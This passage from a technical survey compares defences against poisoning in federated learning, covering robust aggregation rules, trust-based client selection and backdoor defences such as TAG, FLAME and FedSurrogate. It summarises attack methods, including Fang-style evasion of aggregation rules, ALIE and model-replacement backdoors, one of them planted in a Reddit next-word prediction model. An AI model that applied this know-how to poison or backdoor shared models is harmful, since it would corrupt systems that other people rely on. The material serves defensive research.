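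## Byzantine attacks: selection compared with robust aggregation rules

Trust-based selection is meant to identify attackers and exclude them, while robust aggregation rules assume that some attackers will take part and limit the effect a minority of them can have. The two approaches compete most directly as defences against untargeted attacks.

### Four robust rules

Suppose the server receives $n$ updates in a round and the operator expects at most $f$ to come from attackers. Let $\Delta_{i,j}$ be the value that client $i$ sends for parameter $j$.

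The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

$$\mathrm{Median}_j = \mathrm{median}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{n,j}\}.$$

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the set $U_j$ of clients that remain:

$$\mathrm{TrimmedMean}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i\in U_j}\Delta_{i,j}.$$

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N_i$, and outputs the one update with the lowest score:

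$$s_i = \sum_{k\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_k\rVert^2.$$

Krum requires $n > 2f+2$. Each update then has more than $f$ neighbours, so attackers who send nearly identical updates cannot fill their neighbour lists with one another.

Comparing whole updates by distance can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each parameter. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 200. An attacker who sends the honest average with one parameter raised by 10 is also at a squared distance of about 200 from each honest update, although that parameter is off by 1,000 standard deviations.

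Bulyan closes this gap by combining both approaches. As Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, it first uses Krum scores repeatedly to choose a set $S$ of updates, then takes a trimmed mean within that set:

$$\mathrm{Bulyan}_j = \frac{1}{|S|-2f}\sum_{i\in U_j(S)}\Delta_{i,j}.$$

Because Bulyan discards updates twice, it needs more honest clients, at least $4f+3$ clients in all.

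### One attacker among six clients

Five honest clients training a single-parameter model send 0.90, 0.98, 1.00, 1.03 and 1.09, and one attacker sends 100. The honest average is 1.00. With $f=1$ (one assumed attacker), Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. It selects 1.03, which has the lowest score, 0.0070. The attacker's score is about 29,000.

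| Rule | Result | Most attackers allowed among 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 17.5 | 0 |
| Median | 1.015 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.025 | 49, if it trims 49 values at each end |
| Krum | 1.03 | 48 |
| Bulyan | needs a seventh client | 24 |
| Selection that excludes the attacker, then averaging | 1.00 | no fixed limit |
| Selection that misses the attacker, then averaging | 17.5 | 0 |

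Suppose a seventh client sends 1.00. A version of Bulyan keeps the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, then drops the highest and lowest of those. The result is 1.01.

Selection gives the most accurate result when it excludes only the attacker, because it then uses every honest value. If it also excludes the honest client with 0.90, the result is 1.025, the same as the trimmed mean. If it fails to exclude the attacker, the error has no limit, as the proof about weighted sums showed. Whatever the attacker sends, the median stays between 0.99 and 1.015.

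Suppose the server uses one of the two methods for many rounds like this one. Selection followed by averaging has an error of 16.5 whenever it misses the attacker, so to match the median's error of 0.015 on average, it can miss in no more than about one round in 1,100. If the attacker sends 10,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to about one round in 111,000.

### What the guarantees assume

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean, assuming that honest clients' data are IID and that the gradients have limited variance. The guarantee for the median also requires that the gradient distribution not be too skewed, and the guarantee for the trimmed mean requires that extreme gradient values be rare.

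Let $q$ be the share of attackers and $s$ the number of examples per client. For a strongly convex loss, which has a single bowl-shaped minimum, the error of the trained model under the trimmed mean is at most of the order of

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}.$$

The second term is the statistical error that remains without attackers. With 100 clients and 10% attackers the two terms are equal, so the attackers roughly double the error, however many examples each client has. The median's error has an additional term of order $1/s$. Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate on such problems by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

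These rates leave out the number of parameters, $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under the weaker assumption that only the covariance of the gradients is bounded, the errors of the median and the trimmed mean grow in proportion to $\sqrt{qd}$, while the best possible rate is $\sqrt{q}$. The difference is a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

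Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum assumes that honest updates are independent, unbiased estimates of one true gradient, and that their spread is small compared with the length of that gradient. The second condition becomes harder to meet late in training, as the gradient shrinks towards zero. Bulyan inherits both conditions because it uses Krum to choose which updates to aggregate.

### Attacks tailored to the rules

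An attacker who knows the rule does not send 100. Fang, Cao and colleagues published a general method in 2020, and most later attacks follow the same steps:

1. The attackers average the honest updates they can compute from their own clients' data.
2. They choose a harmful direction. Fang and colleagues reverse the sign of every parameter in that average.
3. They simulate the server's rule and try longer and longer steps in that direction.
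4. They send the step that does the most damage while still getting past the rule.

Later versions improve the second step, for example by training the model to make more mistakes and using the resulting direction.

ALIE, which defeated FLARE's distance score by staying within the normal spread of honest updates, needs no such search. Suppose honest values for a parameter follow a bell curve with an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and 20% of clients are attackers who all send a value one standard deviation below the average. The median of all the values is then the point with 37.5% of the honest values below it. That point is 0.32 standard deviations below the honest average, so the median falls from 0.001 to −0.0022 and training moves this parameter the wrong way. Plain averaging shifts by only 0.2 standard deviations, to −0.001, so the median can do worse than no defence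 against attackers who stay inside the normal range.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such a case in *EnCAgg*. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and gave the attackers three methods: ALIE; Min-Max, which also keeps malicious updates close to honest ones; and UA-FedRec, which was designed for news recommendation. The attackers could also behave honestly in some rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

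| Method | No attack | ALIE, 10% attackers | Min-Max, 10% | ALIE, 60% | UA-FedRec, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 5.7 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 16.7 | 10.6 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 79.4 |
| *EnCAgg* | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | above 80 | above 80 |

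Neither trust-based methods nor robust aggregation rules are better against every attack. The median and the trimmed mean are designed to tolerate far more than two attackers among 20 clients, but at that level they did slightly worse than plain averaging under ALIE and Min-Max. These attacks barely reduced Krum's accuracy, but it was lower to begin with. FLTrust was much less accurate than Krum under the same two attacks, but it was the only older method in the table to withstand UA-FedRec when most clients were attackers. Robust rules were more accurate than DBST-FL, another trust-weighted design, on one of the two datasets used to test it.

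*EnCAgg* depends on a strong form of trust by identity, because the server needs at least two clients that are certain to be honest. The server then looks for other updates that cluster with theirs, so it does not need an honest majority.

### Uneven data

All four rules reduce the influence of updates that are far from the others, but honest updates also differ when data are non-IID. Suppose a parameter matters only for a disease that two of five hospitals treat, and the honest updates for it are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.4 but the median is 0, so using the median leaves the parameter unchanged and the model learns nothing about the disease from it, even without an attacker.

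The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and no attackers. The first row comes from Kritharakis and colleagues, and the others from *FedGreed*, a 2025 paper by the same four researchers. A lower Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ means more uneven data.

| Data | Plain averaging | Median | Multi-Krum | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 67.3 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 60.3 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 65.3 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 44.3 |
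| $\alpha=0.1$ | 49.5 | 48.4 | 50.9 | 19.8 |

Krum loses so much because it uses one client's model and discards the others. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, avoids most of this loss. The median lost only one or two points here but about 20 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so its loss depends heavily on the set-up.

Uneven data also make the robust aggregation rules less accurate under attack. When three of the ten clients flipped their labels, the median's accuracy fell from 55.4% at $\alpha=1$ to 32.5% at $\alpha=0.1$, and Multi-Krum's fell from 49.7% to 23.2%. Both rules are designed to tolerate three attackers among ten clients.

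### The case for needing little defence

Most of these experiments assume that at least a tenth of clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such shares are unrealistic for large deployments. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The paper proposes upper limits of 0.1% for attackers who only corrupt training data and 0.01% for attackers who alter updates. The second limit is lower because altering updates requires breaking into the device. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 each, before any spending on engineers.

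Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated training with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which 25 or 50 took part in each round. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters and Purchase of shopping records. With plain averaging and no defence, the paper's introduction reports these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients corrupt their data | 0.01% of clients alter their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
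| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The figures support this for corrupted data, but the losses from altered updates are substantial, at ten points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase. The same paper argues that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a provider and be hard to notice. Its results section, however, puts the FEMNIST loss from altered updates at about two points, not ten. The 0.01% figure for CIFAR-10 cannot describe any fixed group of attackers, because that share of the test's 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

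The paper's measure of damage also favours plain averaging, because it uses the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. In the FEMNIST test, 50 clients took part in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server should receive 2.5 malicious updates on average over the whole run, and the chance of at least one is about 92%. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that one such update, multiplied by a huge number, is enough to ruin the model and prevent further learning, but a model that did well until then keeps its high score. The measure is fair for an operator who saves every version and can return to the best one, but not for one who needs training to continue.

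The evidence is stronger when the server also limits the length of updates. Norm-bounding shrinks every update longer than a threshold and then averages as usual, which limits how far attackers can shift the average, as described earlier for proofs of size. With up to 1% of clients malicious, most attacks reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point under norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points under norm-bounding. At these shares of malicious clients, more elaborate rules add little protection beyond norm-bounding.

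### Which share is realistic

Later work has mostly disputed the setting rather than the measurements. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), by Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, a co-author of the 2021 paper, distinguishes attackers who take over real clients from attackers who register fake ones. They agree that compromised clients make up less than 1% of a well-protected service such as Gboard. But where an application runs on less secure software, an attacker can use a free Android emulator to run many fake phones on one computer, and fake clients can exceed 10% of the total. In a service with 100,000 real clients, about 11,100 fake ones are enough to reach 10%. The paper also describes a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data, and uses its output to make the fake clients' updates more damaging.

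| Setting | Plausible share of attackers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large, protected service; attackers alter updates | up to 0.01% | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| Large, protected service; attackers corrupt data | up to 0.1% | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| Attackers take over real clients | below 1% | Mozaffari and colleagues |
| Attackers can register fake clients | above 10% | Mozaffari and colleagues |

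Attackers who only corrupt data seem to do little harm, even when they make up a larger share of clients. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that accuracy fell by less than 0.2% when under 5% of clients had poisoned data. When 40% of clients each corrupted a quarter of their examples, accuracy fell by 0.81% for a spam detector and 1.21% for an Android malware detector.

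Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also argue that researchers overstate the risk. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they list, only three offer a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan, and seven offer secure aggregation. They object that many experiments place a fixed number of attackers in every round. If ten of 100 clients are chosen at random each round, an attacker would have to control 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at only 1 in 100,000, but that is the chance that one particular client is chosen in all five. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has at least one chosen in about 67% of rounds, and has at least one chosen in every round of a five-round run about 13% of the time.

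Chen and colleagues report measurements only for backdoor attacks and leave untargeted attacks for later work. They also rule out attackers who enlarge their updates, because the damage to ordinary accuracy would reveal the attack. This assumption is reasonable for a backdoor attacker, but an untargeted attacker wants to cause that damage, and plain averaging cannot withstand enlarged updates.

*XFED* (2026) reports a simulation with 10,000 clients, of which 1% took part in each round. The damage grew as the attackers' share rose from 1% to 30%, and the model became nearly unusable. This result is compatible with that of Shejwalkar and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict, because even a 1% share is 100 times the limit they propose for altered updates. The share an operator should assume depends mainly on how hard it is to register a client.

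### Dilution is not trust

In the large systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, attackers are a tiny part of the population and the server picks clients at random, so most rounds include no attacker. This protection does not require scoring the clients. The evidence supports the conclusion that some large systems need no elaborate defence against untargeted attacks, but not the premise that trust scores separate attackers from honest clients.

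Dilution depends on keeping out Sybils, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the operator can do. It also weakens as more clients take part in each round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including an attacker, and a round of 5,000 has about a 39% chance. Dilution offers almost no protection in cross-silo training, where one dishonest hospital among ten is already 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. For that setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professional maintenance to deter attackers, which is closer to everyday trust than to a trust score.

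Trust-based selection can undo the dilution of attackers that random selection provides. Suppose a system has 10,000 clients and 100 places per round. Under random selection, each client takes part about once in 100 rounds. If the server instead gives 70 of the places to the clients with the highest reputations, the same proportion as in *VARS-FL*, an attacker in the top 70 takes part in every round, about 100 times as often. Trust-based selection therefore has to keep nearly all attackers out of the top 70 just to match the protection of random selection.

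### Selecting by loss on trusted data

Two designs from 2025 select clients after training by testing each client's model on a dataset that the server trusts. Both are meant to work even when most clients are attackers, a case in which the median, Krum and the other rules have no guarantee.

In the clustering method of Kritharakis and colleagues, the server measures the loss of every client's model on the trusted data and sorts the losses into two groups, starting from the lowest and highest values. It averages the models in the low-loss group. *FedGreed* ranks the models by loss, starts with the best one, and adds the next to the average as long as the average's loss keeps falling. The new model is therefore one of

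$$\frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\hat w_{(i)}, \qquad j=1,\dots,n,$$

where $\hat w_{(i)}$ is the model with the $i$-th lowest loss.

A short argument shows what the trusted data contribute. Let $F$ be the true loss of a model and $F_S$ its loss on the trusted data, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. The model that *FedGreed* chooses has a trusted loss no higher than that of any honest client's model, because it starts from the best one and accepts only improvements. If $H$ is the set of honest clients, it follows that

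$$F(w_{t+1}) \le F_S(w_{t+1}) + \delta \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}F_S(w_{t+1}^i) + \delta \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}F(w_{t+1}^i) + 2\delta.$$

As long as one client is honest, the new model in each round is at most $2\delta$ worse than the average honest client's model, regardless of how many attackers there are or what they send. The robust rules need an honest majority because they can only compare the clients' updates with each other. The trusted dataset provides a reference that does not depend on the number of attackers.

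The clustering method lacks this protection because it averages every model in the low-loss group. Suppose five honest models have losses near 0.5, four attackers' models have losses of 3, and a fifth attacker sends a model with a loss of 1,000. The method then puts the fifth attacker's model in one group and the other nine models in the other, so the average includes four attackers' models. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that attackers act independently, which excludes this coordinated attack.

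The clustering method was tested on IID data with five attackers among ten clients. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 64.9% and 65.5% under flipped labels, reversed updates and added noise, compared with 67.0% without an attack. Multi-Krum did about equally well on CIFAR-10, although five attackers are more than it is designed to tolerate. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, flipped labels reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy to 49.8%, while the clustering method reached 98.4%. If the attackers' updates resemble one another more than the honest updates do, Multi-Krum favours the attackers' updates.

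The *FedGreed* tests used uneven data and three, five or eight attackers among ten clients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=1$, where every method except Krum reached about 64% to 65% without an attack.

| Method | Flipped labels: 3 | 5 | 8 attackers | Noise: 3 | 5 | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FedGreed* | 63.2 | 61.6 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 32.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 49.7 | 22.7 | 6.3 | 63.4 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
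| Krum | 34.4 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 10.3 |
| Median | 55.4 | 33.6 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Plain averaging | 53.8 | 30.9 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.9 |

The comparison is fair only with three attackers. Five or eight attackers exceed the share that the other rules are designed to tolerate, so those rules are expected to collapse. *FedGreed* kept much of its accuracy when 80% of clients flipped labels, but noise from the same share of clients halved its accuracy.

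At $\alpha=0.1$, *FedGreed* failed where ordinary robust rules did not. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, noise from three attackers reduced its accuracy to 19.4%, while Multi-Krum reached 79.8% and the median 64.8%. On CIFAR-10, *FedGreed* fell to 10.2%, about the rate of random guessing. An honest client with examples of only a few classes trains a model that does badly on a dataset covering all ten, so a noisy model can have a lower loss. The inequality is consistent with this failure because it only requires the new model to be about as good as the average honest client's model, and here those models are poor.

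The trusted dataset was also large. For CIFAR-10, the server scored clients on 5,000 images, as many as the average client had for training, and these came from the same distribution as the test images. The comparisons did not include a model trained only on the server's images. Such a baseline would show how much the federation still adds when two honest clients are left.

### Tolerance with and without a bound

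Selecting clients before training and then taking a plain average tolerates no attackers in the strong sense, because one wrongly admitted client can move the average to any value. The robust rules tolerate a minority of attackers, but their bounds loosen when data are uneven across clients, and attackers within the permitted share have still reduced accuracy by half or more. *FedGreed* tolerates any number of attackers as long as at least one client is honest, the trusted data represent the task, and individual honest models are reasonably good.

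Every method here tolerates some attacks in the weak sense and fails against others. A figure such as "80% malicious clients" should therefore be reported with the attack, the dataset and the value of $\alpha$.

Selection is more useful for meeting a robust rule's conditions. Bulyan needs at least 123 clients to tolerate 30 attackers, so it cannot handle 30 among 100. If a screen removes half of the attackers and a tenth of the honest clients, 15 attackers remain among 78 clients, and Bulyan can tolerate up to 18. The bound would still hold if the screen missed three more attackers, whereas averaging the admitted updates gives no protection if the screen misses even one.

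## Backdoor attacks: what trust scores catch and miss

Backdoors are harder to detect than the attacks in the previous section because the attacker wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, made an image classifier label green cars as birds. Only 30 of the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 show green cars. On a validation set with the same mix, mislabelling every green car would lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice. Other backdoors respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. Clean validation data do not contain the trigger, so accuracy may not change at all.

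Scores based on direction can miss a backdoor too. A backdoor attacker trains on ordinary examples as well as backdoor examples and usually gives the backdoor little weight, so its update may resemble an honest one, as Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, point out. Suppose the attacker's update consists of an honest part of length 1, which points the same way as the server's reference update, and a backdoor part of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The cosine between the whole update and the reference is

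$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.3^2}} \approx 0.96.$$

If an honest client's unusual data turn its update 45 degrees away from the reference, the client scores 0.71, and FLTrust would give it less weight than the attacker. Rescaling would hardly shrink the backdoor part, because the attacker's whole update is only 4% longer than its honest part. Attackers can also train their updates to look normal.

### Model replacement

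An attacker who merely trains on poisoned data contributes one update among many, and averaging dilutes the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced a stronger attack, model replacement. The attacker trains a model $X$ that is accurate on ordinary inputs and contains the backdoor, then enlarges its update so that the server's combined model comes out close to $X$. This is the earlier calculation for plain averaging with $v = X - w_t$. Late in training, the honest updates nearly cancel one another, so the attacker can ignore them and send about

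$$\Delta = \gamma\,(X - w_t),$$

where $1/\gamma$ is the weight the server gives each update. In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 100.

One experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Another trained a model to predict the next word, with about 83,000 Reddit users as clients and 100 taking part per round. A single attacker in a single round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on the main task. The rate then declined gradually.

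In the word-prediction task, controlling eight of 80,000 clients was enough for a 50% success rate, averaged over 100 rounds. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to its results section. Eight clients among 80,000 together send about one update per 100 rounds on average. A screen that removed 90% of 80 attackers would leave eight, enough to reach the same success rate.

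A backdoor stays in the model after the attacker is identified, and fades only as honest updates overwrite it. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports a test with plain averaging in which the attack success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attackers stopped. A reputation system that lowers a client's score after a successful attack can stop that client from planting another backdoor, but the first one may remain for a long time.

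A server that could see individual updates would easily notice one enlarged 100 times. Secure aggregation hides them, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue, as *SAFELearning* later did, that it makes model replacement easier. This is true of the basic protocol, but the proofs of size described earlier would exclude the enlarged update without revealing it.

However, limiting the length of updates does not stop several attackers who work together. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 clients in one round, clipping every update to a maximum length and adding random noise to the average. The backdoor still worked when at least 50 of the clients were attackers. Fifty attackers can shift the average by at most a twentieth of the permitted length, by the bound given earlier. Lower limits and stronger noise stopped the attack but also made the model much less accurate at predicting words.

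### Weak and strong triggers

*When Does Trust Help?* examines how far trust scores reduce backdoors in network intrusion detection. Ten clients, two of them malicious by default, train a small neural network to recognise different types of attack traffic. The malicious clients reverse their updates and also plant a backdoor that makes the model classify a traffic record as harmless when a fixed amount (the trigger's magnitude) is added to certain features. The server holds at least 1,024 clean examples that no client has and does not know the trigger. The study used three datasets and ran each configuration with six random seeds.

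The study's own trust score, RepGuard, compares how models process the server's clean examples. The server trains a root model on these examples and scores client $i$ by

$$s_i = w_r \cos(\bar\phi_i, \bar\phi_0) + w_\ell\, \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_0) + w_a\, \mathrm{acc}_i.$$

The first term compares the two models' internal features, averaged over each traffic class. The second compares their raw output scores, and the third is the client model's accuracy. The three terms' weights add up to 1. The server keeps the six highest-scoring clients, gives those with higher scores more weight, and mixes the result with the root model's update.

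The table shows average attack success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Trigger magnitude | No defence | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.5 | 40 | 23 | 10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 5 | 95 | 93 | 97 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 5 | 33 | about 100 | about 100 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 5 | 100 | 59 | 57 |

With the strong trigger on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, attack success was between 93% and 97% both without trust scoring and with it, including under two variants of RepGuard. Trust scoring still improved the model's ordinary performance. RepGuard raised macro-F1, which weights rare and common traffic classes equally, from 0.30 to 0.68. An operator who looked only at macro-F1 would conclude that the defence had worked.

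With the weak trigger, trust scoring cut the attack success rate from 40% to 23% with FLTrust and to 10% with RepGuard. At trigger magnitudes of 2 and above, the rate was close to 100% with or without a defence. This is probably because the model needs many poisoned updates to learn a weak trigger but only a few to learn a strong one, so removing some of them helps only against the weak trigger. This fits the earlier *Federated Art Chase* result, in which FLTrust nearly eliminated a weak backdoor.

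According to the paper, trust scores hinder backdoor attacks by forcing attackers to use larger triggers, which are easier to detect. This benefit depends on someone inspecting the inputs once the model is in use, and the experiments did not include such inspection.

The other two datasets gave opposite results. On NF-ToN-IoT, the undefended model had the lowest attack success rate, but the paper attributes this to a weak classifier. A defence that helps the model learn its main task may also help it learn the backdoor. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, trust scoring reduced the strong backdoor's success rate from almost 100% to 59% with FLTrust and 40% with the best RepGuard variant. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. About 96% of the records in this dataset are harmless traffic, and no method learned the rarest classes, so the result may not carry over to more balanced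 data.

RepGuard had a clearer advantage over FLTrust when data were very uneven. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and a trigger magnitude of 1, attack success was 48% with RepGuard, 86% with FLTrust and 100% with no defence. With four attackers among the ten clients, the rates were 64%, 100% and 99% respectively. Even with RepGuard, an attacker can still get a lot of traffic past the detector.

The study also tested an attacker who knew about RepGuard and tried to avoid detection. This attacker succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 40% for the standard attacker. This somewhat supports the second premise, that trust scores remain effective when attackers know how the scoring works, but the paper acknowledges that stronger attacks of this kind exist.

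All these averages are imprecise. In one test, RepGuard's average attack success rate was 49% with a standard deviation of 28 points. With six seeds, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 20% to 78%. RepGuard averaged 40%, 64% and 68% in other tests in the paper that appear to use the same conditions. In an early trial with three seeds, RepGuard appeared to have a large, significant advantage on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, but this disappeared with six seeds. The study also used only ten clients, one small network and one type of trigger. Its results are good evidence that trust scoring can fail completely against a backdoor, but they only weakly indicate how much it helps when it works.

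### Comparing outputs class by class

Lavond and colleagues also compare models on clean data, but with better results. Their defence, TAG, looks for a side effect of backdoors. Even on clean inputs, a backdoored model's raw output scores tend to differ from those of honest models, most of all for the class that the attacker wants the model to choose. In each round, a trusted client trains on a small clean dataset. The server then runs every client's model on those data and keeps client $j$ only if

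$$\max_c D\big(o_c^{(j)}, o_c^{(G)}\big) \le \beta\,\max_c D\big(o_c^{(T)}, o_c^{(G)}\big).$$

Here $o_c$ is a model's output scores for class $c$, $j$ is the client's model, $G$ is the current shared model, and $T$ is the trusted client's model. $D$ measures the difference between two sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The server therefore excludes a client if its training changed the scores for any one class much more than the trusted client's training did.

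The team tested TAG on three image datasets, with the same attackers taking part in every round. TAG prevented the backdoor when 10%, 20% or 40% of the updates were malicious. The median and the trimmed mean failed at all three levels, and FLTrust delayed the backdoor in some settings without preventing it. FLTrust and TAG both rely on clean data at the server, so TAG probably did better because it compares outputs rather than the directions of updates.

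RepGuard also compares outputs, but it failed against strong triggers, possibly because it combines several measures into one score. This can hide a large change in a single class, whereas TAG uses the largest change in any class. The two studies used different data and attacks, so this explanation is a guess.

TAG relies on the backdoor changing the outputs for some class on clean inputs. The threshold can also become too loose. In two of the three datasets $\beta$ was 2, so if the trusted client's own distance exceeded 0.5, the threshold would exceed 1 and exclude nobody. Lavond and colleagues smooth the threshold over several rounds because a single round's value is unstable.

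### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME combines three steps so that each deals with backdoored updates the others might miss. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, describe each round as follows:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models and looks for a cluster containing more than half of them. It excludes all models outside this cluster.
2. It takes the median length $S$ of all updates, including the excluded ones, and shortens any longer update to $S$.
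3. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation proportional to $S$.

The clustering removes updates that point in unusual directions, and clipping shrinks oversized ones. Backdoored updates that pass both steps are close to honest updates, so their effect should be weak enough for the noise to erase. Without these steps, the noise would have to be much stronger. In a test on traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, removing every backdoor with noise alone required noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, which reduced accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

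FLAME relies on most clients being honest, and in tests by Nguyen and colleagues it failed once more than half were malicious. Below that share, it reduced attack success to between 0% and 4% under four backdoor attacks. In one test, attackers varied the amount of poisoned data to blur the boundary between honest and malicious updates. Clustering alone left attack success at 100%, but the full defence reduced it to 0%. Nguyen and colleagues also give a proof that enough noise removes backdoors, but part of it covers only linear models, and they rely on experiments for neural networks.

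An independent test of FLAME gave much worse results. Dao and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and picked ten clients at random in each round. FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and attack success was 84.2%, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. Only 4.1% of the updates it excluded were malicious. Excluding honest updates increases an attacker's share of the average. For example, if one of ten clients is an attacker and FLAME excludes four honest ones, the attacker's share rises from 10% to 17%.

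The next table shows attack success rates, in per cent, from the same benchmark. The trigger is a fixed pattern in the first two columns of results, while in the last column attackers optimise it to exploit features the model already uses.

| Defence | Enlarged updates in one round | Normal-sized updates in many rounds | Optimised trigger in many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 | 100 |
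| Clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 100 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 100 |
| FLAME | not reported | 84.2 | 100 |

Clipping stopped the enlarged updates but did little against repeated updates of normal size. Krum stopped the repeated updates but did little against the enlarged ones, because they were close to one another. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can choose the kind of update it handles badly.

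No defence in the table reduced the success of the optimised trigger. Dao and colleagues report that it worked up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned any update. Client selection could not have prevented this part of the attack, because the trigger exploited a model that honest training had produced.

### Replacing suspicious layers

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, try to avoid excluding so many honest clients. A neural network consists of layers, and backdoors tend to affect only a few of them. For each layer $\ell$, the server measures how much the $N$ clients' updates disagree in direction:

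$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\big).$$

It selects the five layers with the greatest disagreement and clusters clients by their updates to those layers alone. The largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients, becomes the trusted group. A second check, which accumulates evidence over many rounds, removes some clients from the trusted group and readmits some outside it.

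For each client that remains suspect, the server replaces the five selected layers of its update with those of the most similar trusted client, keeps the other layers, and gives the result a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. The aim is to remove the backdoor without losing what the client learned about the main task.

The tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$). The table shows percentages averaged over three backdoor attacks.

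| Dataset and defence | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 90.1 | 81.9 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | 83.3 | 1.8 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, *FedSurrogate* | 87.7 | 1.8 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 69.8 | 76.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, FLAME | 56.8 | 0.3 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100, *FedSurrogate* | 66.7 | 0.2 | 5 |

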